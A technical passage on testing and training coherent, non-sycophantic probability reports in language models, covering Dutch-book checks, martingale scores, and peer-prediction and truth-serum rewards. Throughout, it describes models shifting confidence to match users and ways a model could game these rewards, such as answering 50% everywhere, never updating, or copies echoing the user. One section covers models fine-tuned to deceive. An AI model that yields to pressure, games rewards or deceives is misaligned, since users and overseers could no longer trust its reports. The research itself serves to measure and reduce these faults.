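| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Of these four rules, the conditional one best predicted accuracy on both sets. On the news questions, models that followed the negation rule more closely tended to be less accurate. A developer who picks one convenient check could therefore rank models badly.

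Checking a few rules can also miss contradictions. Suppose a model gives a shipment a 0.5 probability of arriving in each of June, July and August. Any two of these probabilities could be right together, since they add up to 1, but all three add up to 1.5. The linear program finds a guaranteed profit of 0.17 by betting a third of a unit against each month. It finds every contradiction among the events in a test, but not those involving events that the developer left out.

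Paleka and colleagues also measure profit differently. They imagine that the model runs a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, following a logarithmic rule. For an event to which the model gives probability a and its opposite b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The probabilities 0.50 and 0.60 sum to 1.10, and 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90. Each sum differs from 1 by 0.10, so the linear program assigns 0.05 to each pair. The logarithmic measure gives a profit of 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because an error of the same size in probability is a larger error in odds near 0 or 1.

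### Training a model to be coherent

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. A developer writes a set of events with known logical relationships, asks the model for the probability of each, and solves the linear program to find the profit. This requires no outcomes or human ratings, so it works for events decades away. The penalty also shrinks smoothly to zero as the answers become coherent. A second model could search for new questions to which the first gives incoherent answers.

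The proposal is part of a wider argument about representation theorems, which show that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if a single objective could explain it. De Finetti's theorem is the equivalent for probabilities, with a probability distribution in place of the objective. Andrews suggests similar penalties for inconsistent spending decisions and inconsistent choices under uncertainty.

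Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, suggest a looser reward for forecasting models. A model that predicts the winner of an election would also answer related questions, such as who will lead the polls in October, and earn extra reward for answering them well. They worry that a model rewarded only for outcomes can do well by making extreme predictions without sound reasoning. They report no experiments testing the proposal.

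Training on outcomes alone may improve coherence somewhat. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, with a reward that combined accuracy and the Brier score. On Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, the average guaranteed profit fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026, although the reward did not measure consistency. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement, but its detailed results support only the smaller figure. Violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

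Adding a coherence penalty to the Brier score produced much larger gains. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, and stricter or looser versions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and revise each forecast. The loss gave about equal weight to the Brier score, violations of the logical rules, and distance from the original forecasts. Violations fell by 83–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

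Most of the gain in accuracy depended on GPT-5.1's reasoning. When the smaller model saw only the probabilities, the Brier score improved by 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but the model needs the evidence behind each forecast to work out which one to change.

### Coherence without accuracy

A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent and still badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that a model could pass several of their consistency checks, including negation and paraphrase, by answering 50% to everything. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, violations of that rule fell, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved.

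Yuan and colleagues also had a language model reconcile the forecasts without training it for the task. Its revisions removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

Moving a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set guarantees a small improvement, but only for the set as a whole. Yuan and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, both forecasts become 0.45, and their combined squared error falls by at least 0.005 whatever happens. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction replaces an accurate first forecast with an inaccurate one, so a user who asked only the first question would be worse off.

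Calibration does not guarantee coherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, even when their confidence appeared well calibrated. Common methods of improving calibration left these contradictions unchanged. Developers therefore have to measure calibration and coherence separately.

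### When every probability moves towards the user

A coherence test can miss sycophancy completely. Suppose the importer asks "Are you sure?" and the model changes all its probabilities to match:

| Claim | Before the objection | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The shipment needs an ordinary licence | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| The shipment needs a special licence | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| The shipment needs one of the two | 0.70 | 0.40 |
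| The shipment needs no licence | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Each column is coherent, so a bettor who can use only one of them has no guaranteed profit. A model that gives way by averaging its own probabilities with the user's also passes the test, whatever weights it uses, because a weighted average of two coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent.

A coherence penalty would therefore not discourage a model from giving in to conversational pressure. It could even lead the model to give in on more questions, because once the model has given in on one, it can stay consistent by giving in on all the related ones.

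The usual test setup makes the problem easy to overlook. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and checking coherence only within that role, since different roles might reasonably give different answers. A developer who put neutral questions in one batch and questions asked under pressure in another would never compare the two sets of answers.

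### Two prices for one event

The remedy is to let the bettor trade at prices from both columns. The bettor buys half a unit of the bet that the shipment needs a licence at the later price of 0.40, paying 0.20, and sells half a unit of the same bet at the earlier price of 0.70, receiving 0.35. If the shipment needs a licence, the bettor receives 0.50 on the bet it bought and owes 0.50 on the one it sold. If it doesn't, neither bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.15 per unit staked.

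In general, the guaranteed profit is half the difference between the two prices. The same linear program can treat the two reports as separate events that happen in the same outcomes. The result doesn't show which price is wrong, and a model that gives the same bad answer twice passes the check.

A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 yields the same profit as a fall from 0.55 to 0.51. Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic measure gives the first fall about ten times as much weight, and the log-odds penalty for training on neutral references makes the difference in weight larger still.

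Dragonevskiy applies the two-price test to the same question asked in different formats and explains why ordinary training on text would make a model fail it. Suppose half the writers in the training data say that shipments like this one need a licence and half say they don't. If 80% of the formal texts come from the first group and 80% of the casual texts come from the second, a model that predicts text perfectly will give a probability of 0.80 that a licence is needed when asked formally and 0.20 when asked casually. Each answer correctly predicts that kind of text, but together they guarantee a bettor a profit of 0.30 per unit staked. More data would not help, because the model is already doing what its training rewards. A leading question could plausibly have the same effect if such questions usually precede agreement in the training data.

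Dragonevskiy measured the effect by asking models the same questions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The average profit was 0.151 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for the 3B version and 0.064 for the 7B version. He then trained the 1.5B model to reduce both this profit and the profit from contradictions between a claim and its negation.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Profit from negation (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) |
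|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, Brier score and profit penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Only the profit penalty made the two formats agree better. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8% with the penalty and 83.2% for the model trained only on correct answers. The Brier score was still essential. In an earlier experiment without it, two of four training runs became coherent but lost accuracy, and their answers to simple chains of reasoning were no better than chance. Some of the failed models put every probability at 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were largely unrelated to the truth.

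These results come from varying the format and reading probabilities from the model's tokens. Dragonevskiy did not test whether the same penalty would keep a stated probability steady after a user objects. A developer could test this by replacing the two formats with a neutral question and the same question under pressure.

The comparison is fair only if the added remark was not evidence. If an importer who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should move from 0.70 to 0.50, but the comparison would penalise it by 0.10 per unit staked. The log-odds penalty has the same fault. Dragonevskiy requires equal prices only across versions of a question that the developer has declared equivalent in meaning. People choose the format of a question freely, so the format is not evidence about the answer. "Are you sure?" is not evidence either if the importer says it to every answer.

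An honest opinion is different because the bettor cannot choose what it will be. A bettor who bets against the licence at 0.70 and waits for the importer's view cannot count on the price falling to 0.50. The importer may agree with the model, in which case the price should rise to 0.84 and the bettor would lose money by closing the bet. If the importer disagrees, a developer who knows how reliable the importer is can again allow for the opinion by comparing the model's report with 0.50 instead of 0.70. A report of 0.40 would count as an overreaction of 0.05 per unit staked.

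## Checking whether changes of confidence can be predicted

Comparing two probabilities that a model reports for the same event penalises every change between them, so the developer has to know that the model received no evidence between the two reports. A looser requirement allows the probability to change, but not in a direction that anyone could have predicted. If a model's confidence usually falls as conversations go on, its early reports are too high or its later ones are too low.

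### Why the expected change should be zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a shipment needs a licence but expects to say 60% tomorrow, after reading a new ruling. The forecaster already thinks the ruling will, on balance, support the claim, so they should say 60% now. They can still expect to change their mind, as long as the possible rises and falls in their estimate, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

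The proof uses the law of total expectation: averaging a quantity within each possible case, and then averaging those results in proportion to how probable the cases are, gives the overall average. Let the quantity be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let the cases be the messages m that the forecaster might receive. Then

expected probability tomorrow = sum over m of P(m) × P(claim given m) = sum over m of P(claim and m) = P(claim)

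The last term is today's probability. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities that behaves this way a martingale.

When the importer is right 70% of the time, agreement should raise the model's probability from 0.70 to 0.845 and disagreement should lower it to 0.50. The model should expect agreement with probability 0.58, so its average probability after hearing from the importer should be 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.50, or 0.70. If this average differed from 0.70, a bettor could trade on the expected change and profit on average, but the profit would not be guaranteed as it is in a Dutch book.

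### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test of models' reasoning. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the written reasoning and fills in a probability for the claim after each step. The researchers then fit a line across many questions:

change in probability = a + M × earlier probability

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If changes are unpredictable, the earlier probability does not correlate with the change, and M differs from zero only by chance. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative M means that probabilities tend to return towards the middle. M alone does not detect a uniform drift. A model that added 0.05 to every probability would have M = 0 and a = 0.05, so a developer should check both numbers.

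The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on the Reddit questions. When M is 0.103, a probability of 0.80 gains about 0.06 more per reasoning step than a probability of 0.20 does. In debates about forecasts, M never differed significantly from zero. Telling models to question their own opinion made little difference overall.

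On forecasts, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a score just better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. The link held after adjustments for model and prompt, but it is a correlation across setups and does not establish the paper's claim that entrenchment causes the errors. The researchers did not show the same link for paper decisions.

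A model will also show a positive slope if it starts with an overly cautious estimate and reasons its way to a well-supported view, even though only its first report was wrong. In addition, the judge is instructed to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the figures measure how convincing the reasoning is to a reader, which may differ from the confidence the model would state.

The score also does not measure sycophancy, because the model reasoned without a user to agree with. He and colleagues tested the sycophantic GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Its slope on the Reddit questions was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for the version available a week later, although the prompts differed.

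### Movement without a gain in certainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a different test from the same property. It measures movement by summing the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

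Their example is the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0 and total movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 0.50 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

The difference between the two quantities is called excess movement. For a change from p to p′, it simplifies to

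(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

For a rational forecaster, p − p′ averages zero at any p, so the whole expression also averages zero. A positive average means that probabilities drift towards one half, and a negative average means that they drift away from it.

Suppose the importer asks "Are you sure?" and the model drops from 0.70 to 0.50. The importer then says thanks, and the model returns to 0.70. Each change adds 0.04 of movement, and the model ends no more certain than it began, so its excess movement is 0.08. A single exchange like this proves little, since good evidence can also point one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main statistical test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take about 38 such exchanges.

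Human forecasters also change their probabilities too much. Among more than 3,000 people who predicted geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. An average can hide opposite errors, because people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. To separate these errors, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sorts the data by something known in advance that is related to the strength of the evidence, such as the time left until the outcome. The formula also misses some predictable changes. Any change that starts from exactly 0.50 has zero excess movement, even if the model always moves to 0.75.

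### When measurement error looks like overreaction

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to models choosing laboratory experiments. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed batches of candidates such as proteins or reaction conditions, saw the recorded results, and proposed more. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be part of the best candidate. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score negative at every step, so the models overreacted to new results. The first update was about three times as large as later ones.

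This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, but their models reasoned without receiving anything new, whereas the biochemistry models received new data in every round. A user's objection is also new input, so overreaction may be the more likely fault in conversation. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to conflicting advice.

Both tests can also accuse a rational forecaster of overreacting. If a judge reads one probability too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and the fall looks like a predictable change. When the errors are independent and have variance σ², a rational forecaster's slope becomes

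M = −σ² ÷ (variance of the true probabilities + σ²)

and excess movement rises by 2σ² per step. The variation that Guo and Cui saw in Llama's answers to identical prompts, a standard deviation of 11.6 points, would add 0.027 to excess movement with every message, a third of what the importer's "Are you sure?" produced above.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the reading from one step earlier. That reading is related to the true probability, but its error does not affect the later readings:

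corrected M = covariance(change, previous reading) ÷ covariance(current reading, previous reading)

For a simulated rational forecaster with noisy readings, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the slope corrected for noise was 0.002. The language models still overreacted after the correction. A developer may not want to correct for all of this noise, because a user who sees only one number also acts on its random error.

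### Training away the drift

A model can change its probabilities even when the only new text is its own. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers visible. They instructed the models to draw each answer at random from their own probabilities. These answers add no information about the question, so the average probability of each option should be the same at every position in the list.

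In Llama 3.1 8B it shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An earlier test, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), found nearly the reverse on artificial tasks such as continuing a series of coin flips. Most models satisfied the martingale property over short continuations and violated it over long ones. The timing of the drift evidently depends on the task.

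Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift in two ways. They put a few "seed" answers into the prompt, which they had obtained by asking the question separately. They also fine-tuned the model so that its probabilities for early answers matched its average probabilities for later ones:

loss = −sum over options of (later probability) × ln(earlier probability)

The later probabilities count as fixed targets, so only the earlier ones move. Training on common-sense questions reduced drift on all three question sets in both Llama and OLMo 3 7B. Accuracy with seed answers stayed close to that of asking once. The effect on Llama's calibration error was uneven:

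| Method | Exam questions | Science questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, no training | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Five seed answers, no training | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| One seed answer, after training | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Five seed answers, after training | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Each set had only 100 or 200 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers stress that the martingale property is necessary for sound updating but does not ensure calibration.

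Applying this loss unchanged to conversations would be a mistake. If simulated users always object and the model's confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.50, the loss pulls the first report down to 0.50. The drift disappears because the model lowers its confidence before anyone objects. To correct the later report instead, the developer has to keep the first one fixed, as consistency training does.

### A model that yields equally in both directions

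Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.40. It moves to 0.55 when a user says "I think it's true" and to 0.25 when a user says "I think it's false". If half the users say each, the average is still 0.40, so the model passes the plain test even though every user changed its answer.

The other tests do no better. If the model moves every starting probability up or down by 0.15 in this way, the change is unrelated to the starting point and the Martingale Score is zero. Excess movement also cancels:

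| Quantity | User says true | User says false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Excess movement | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Change × stance (true = 1, false = −1) | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

These tests cannot detect the fault because the same numbers could be correct. If users said "true" about 69% of true claims and 38% of false ones, Bayes' rule would require a confidence of exactly 0.55 after "true" and 0.25 after "false". Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that beliefs pass their test if they would be rational for some other source of evidence.

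Some sycophantic patterns do not cancel out completely. A model that moved a quarter of the way towards the user's answer would go from 0.40 to 0.55 or 0.30, for an average of 0.425. With enough conversations, the plain test would detect this drift towards one half.

The last row of the table shows how to detect symmetric yielding. If software assigns the user's stance at random, the stance is not evidence about the claim, so the expected change in confidence should be zero both among users who say "true" and among users who say "false". Multiplying each change by the stance keeps upward and downward errors from cancelling. Real users' stances may be evidence about the claim, so the developer would first have to subtract the change that this evidence warrants.

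*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) used a similar design. Seven open models followed a Reddit user's account of a personal conflict, told over several messages, and predicted whether the community would blame that user. The researchers rewrote each account in a neutral, conceding or defensive style without changing the facts, so the style should not affect the prediction. The style had little effect on the final verdict. But the models favoured the user more when they replied during the conversation than when they only read the same account. A developer who varied only the user's style would have missed this bias.

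### Repeating the same objection

A developer who cannot randomise the user's stance can still script the repetitions. If the script sends "I think it's false" four times regardless of what the model replies, only the first message can be evidence, so the three repeats should not change the model's confidence on average.

The fall from 0.40 to 0.25 halves the odds. A model that treats each repeat as a new, independent opinion would continue to 0.14 and then 0.08, and anyone who knew the script could predict the direction. The simplest measure is the average change after the first objection, counted as positive when it is toward the user's view. Excess movement is harder to interpret in this case. It is negative for this decline, because the probability moves away from 0.5, but positive for a decline that starts at 0.90.

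*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives some reason to expect such drift. It found that three models adopted a wrong opinion more often when the user stated it over several rounds instead of once, though it recorded answers rather than probabilities.

The developer has to track the probability of one fixed claim, rather than the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently gives. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its reported confidence stayed almost the same, and no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. If a model goes from 90% sure that a licence is necessary to 90% sure that it isn't, its confidence is unchanged, but its probability that the licence is necessary has dropped from 0.90 to 0.10.

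Confidence can also drift without any objection. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) had models build on their own answers for five turns. On open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant overall change. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models hints with no useful content in a guessing game and found that one common measure of confidence often still rose. A test of repeated objections therefore has to compare confidence with that in a neutral conversation of the same length.

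### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

The martingale property holds under the forecaster's own expectations, which a developer cannot observe. For example, a model at 0.40 might assign equal probability to the user saying "true" or "false", and move to 0.55 after "true" and 0.25 after "false". Its later reports would then average 0.40 under its own expectations, as the property requires. But if 80% of actual users say "true", its later reports average 0.49 and it fails the test.

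Poor calibration also makes changes of confidence predictable. A model that gives 0.90 to claims that are true 60% of the time will, on average, lower its confidence as it sees evidence. It will fail this check even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly to each message. A developer who sees a predictable fall should therefore compare the model's first reports with known outcomes before attributing the fall to its updates.

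A model that never changes its probability passes every test in this section. Its changes are all zero, so their average is zero for any stance and any number of repetitions. It still passes when the true outcome is added to the end of the record, if its first reports were calibrated. For example, if it stays at 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, the expected squared jump to the outcome is 0.21, which equals the initial uncertainty.

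This matters most if a developer uses one of these tests as a reward. He et al. suggest training on the Martingale Score, but a model can most easily reach zero by repeating its first probability. The developer could add a Brier score on the later probabilities, in conversations where some messages are informative. Repeating the first probability would then make the model less accurate whenever a message should have changed it.

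## Scoring reports when the truth is not available

A Brier score needs an outcome, but many questions users ask never get one. Nobody will establish whether a research proposal deserved funding, and the outcome of a forecast about 2060 will come too late to train on. Consistency training and coherence tests need no outcomes, but a model can satisfy both and still be badly wrong. Economists have developed an alternative called peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's report.

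### Predicting another reporter's answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for situations such as product reviews, where buyers' experiences may be the only information available. It has four steps:

1. Each reviewer forms a private judgement and reports it.
2. The organiser picks another reviewer as that person's peer.
3. From the first report, the organiser uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the peer is to give each possible report.
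4. A proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with the peer's actual report, and the first reviewer receives the result as a score.

Suppose two reporters assess a research proposal whose quality is equally likely to be high or low, and each one's judgement is right 80% of the time. If one judges it high, the other does too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The organiser therefore turns a report of "high" into a 0.68 probability that the peer says "high", and a report of "low" into a 0.32 probability. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a reporter who judges the proposal high and has an honest peer expects:

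honest report: 0.68 × (1 − 0.68)² + 0.32 × 0.68² = 0.218

false report: 0.68 × (1 − 0.32)² + 0.32 × 0.32² = 0.347

Rewarding buyers for agreeing with each other would not always encourage honesty. In an example from Miller and colleagues, good and bad products are equally common, and 85% of buyers have a good experience with a good product, compared with 45% with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to report a good one with probability 0.54, so a reward for agreement would encourage the first buyer to lie. Peer prediction avoids this by using the first buyer's report to forecast the next one, then scoring the first buyer on that forecast. A "bad" report lowers the forecast probability of a good report only to 0.54, which matches what the buyer expects. Under the logarithmic score, the buyer's expected loss is 0.69 for an honest report and 0.75 for a lie.

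The organiser has to know how common each quality is and how often it leads to each judgement, and the reporters have to share these beliefs. Their judgements also have to be independent of each other given the true quality. Even then, the proof shows only that honesty is a reporter's best response when their peer is honest.

### When every reporter gives the same answer

If both reporters always say "high", each receives a Brier score of (1 − 0.68)², or 0.102. This is better than the 0.218 they would expect from reporting honestly, although their reports contain no information. Neither gains by changing alone, since a reporter who switched to "low" would score (1 − 0.32)², or 0.462.

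People would have to coordinate to exploit this. Copies of one model can do it without any plan, because they read the same message and tend to react in the same way. Suppose a user insists that the proposal is excellent, and each copy gives in with probability λ and otherwise reports honestly. A copy that judges the proposal low scores better by saying "high" if its peer is more likely than not to say "high":

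λ + (1 − λ) × 0.32 > 0.5

This is true once λ exceeds about 0.26. Above that rate, the reward favours giving in, so training on it would make the copies give in even more often.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer earns

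information score = ln(actual share giving this answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, turned back into an ordinary number. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives it. The prediction earns a separate score, which is highest when the prediction matches the actual shares:

prediction score = sum over answers of (actual share) × ln(predicted share ÷ actual share)

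Honest answers score better on average because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the proposal example, reporters who judge it high predict that 68% will say "high", and the rest predict 32%. If the proposal is good and the group is large, 80% say "high", while the geometric mean of the predictions is 58.5%. Answering "high" then scores 0.31, and answering "low" scores −0.62. A reporter who judges the proposal high is 80% sure it is good, so they expect an information score of 0.13 from honesty and −0.43 from lying.

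If everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1/1), or zero, so people no longer score higher by all giving the same answer than by answering honestly. The method still assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, although the organiser doesn't need to know those beliefs. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) consider the method's biggest limitation to be that its proofs require infinitely many people.

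The truth serum can also penalise giving in to a user, provided the predictions account for the user's influence. Suppose the user says "high" and half of a large group gives in. The table shows the expected information score of a reporter who judges the proposal low.

| What the group's predictions assume | Honest report ("low") | Giving in ("high") |
|---|---|---|
| Half the group gives in | 0.13 | −0.09 |
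| Nobody gives in | −0.57 | 0.47 |

When the predictions ignore the user's influence, the user's answer turns out more common than expected, and the score rewards it.

### Training with the truth serum

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score as a training reward. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answered true-or-false questions that came with a user's opinion. It wrote 64 responses to each question, each with an answer and a guess at the percentage of people who would say "true". The 64 responses served as the group, so the reward did not use the correct answers.

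Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23 of the 100 test questions. After training, it changed 4 answers, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers instead reduced the number of changed answers to 5. Fine-tuning on synthetic data, the method of Wei and colleagues, reduced it to 1 with about one-eightieth of the computation, but that method needs correct answers.

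Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group with accurate predictions, an honest answer scores higher on average than one that follows the user. This holds even if most of the other responses follow the user, as long as some do not. Their experiments partly support this account. When they dropped the prediction score, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything, as one would expect if nothing kept the predictions accurate.

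Other results are harder to explain. Training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward, even though a response's prediction score does not depend on its own answer. A simpler scheme, which asks for no predictions and gives a larger reward for matching a peer on a rare answer, reduced it by 15 points. Two variants of the truth serum with stronger guarantees for small groups had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers is what matters, but they ran each experiment only once.

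The method also worked less well on other models. Of four others, only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on the true-or-false questions, and only under the prompt used in training. The researchers had to select by hand a version of Phi-3 from earlier in training, because further training made it answer the same way regardless of the user's opinion. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models showed no significant change.

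If all 64 responses give in and predict that the others will too, they all earn zero, and the reward provides no signal for changing them. The reward works only while some responses still resist. It also favours whatever the model already believes, including its mistakes. And it does not train the model's stated confidence in its answer, because the percentage in each response is a guess about other people.

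### Comparing answers across several questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make uninformative agreement worthless without asking for predictions:

reward = agreement on this question − agreement expected from the reporters' answers to other questions

Agreement is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In the proposal example, honest reporters each say "high" half the time, so they would agree on 50% of proposals by chance. They agree on 68%, for an average reward of 0.18. Reporters who always say "high" agree every time, but the agreement expected from their other answers is also 1, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

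The scheme requires several questions with two possible answers and the same starting odds. Each reporter must also answer some questions that the peer doesn't, and be right more often than chance. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the scheme to questions with more than two answers.

Kong and Schoenebeck explain that such schemes work because they pay reporters for the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one person's answer reveals about the other's. Distorting an answer can never increase this quantity. In the example, it is about 0.10 bits for honest reporters and zero for those who always say "high". With many similar questions, honesty is a best strategy whatever the other reporters do. But reporters who consistently swap "high" and "low" earn as much as honest ones.

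These guarantees assume that each reporter has only one piece of information about each question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students who grade essays can also see each essay's length and formatting, and could base their grades on those without reading it. The researchers prove that no scheme of this general kind that relies on the reports alone can guarantee that honest reporting scores highest, because it cannot distinguish the intended information from anything else the reporters share.

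A user's opinion is this kind of shared information. Suppose users favour "high" on half the questions and "low" on the rest, regardless of quality. Two copies that always echo the user agree every time and score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, well above the 0.18 for honesty. If the peer echoes the user at rate λ, echoing scores 0.50λ and honesty scores 0.18 × (1 − λ), so echoing is again the better strategy once λ exceeds 0.26.

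A developer who writes the users' messages could prevent this by calculating expected agreement separately for questions where the user said "high" and questions where the user said "low". Copies that always echo the user would then earn zero. This works only for pressure the developer knows about, and copies could still agree because of something else, such as the proposal's writing style.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They show that this can make honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do, with fewer checks than the peer-prediction schemes they studied would need. For a language model, this means applying a proper score to the questions whose answers are known. But while students don't know which essays a teacher will check, a model may be able to tell a trivia question with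 a known answer from a matter of judgement. Calibration also often carries over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Using a small model to score larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to answers in free text. A separate model, which they call the expert, calculates how much one answer helps it predict another:

score = log(probability of the peer's answer given this answer) − log(probability of the peer's answer)

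They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller than Llama. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on direct ratings from a model with 7 billion parameters.

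The researchers also tested whether a model's honest answer scored higher than its deceptive one. The table shows how often it did for some of the pairings, where 50% is chance.

| Expert | Answers from Mistral 7B | Answers from Qwen2.5-7B | Answers from Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
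| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |

Qiu and colleagues report that resistance to deception increases as the expert gets smaller relative to the models it scores. They suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. The table only loosely fits this trend, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert did worse than both the smaller and the larger Qwen experts. Expert size mattered more for detecting correct answers, where the score's correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A developer would have to choose the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers.

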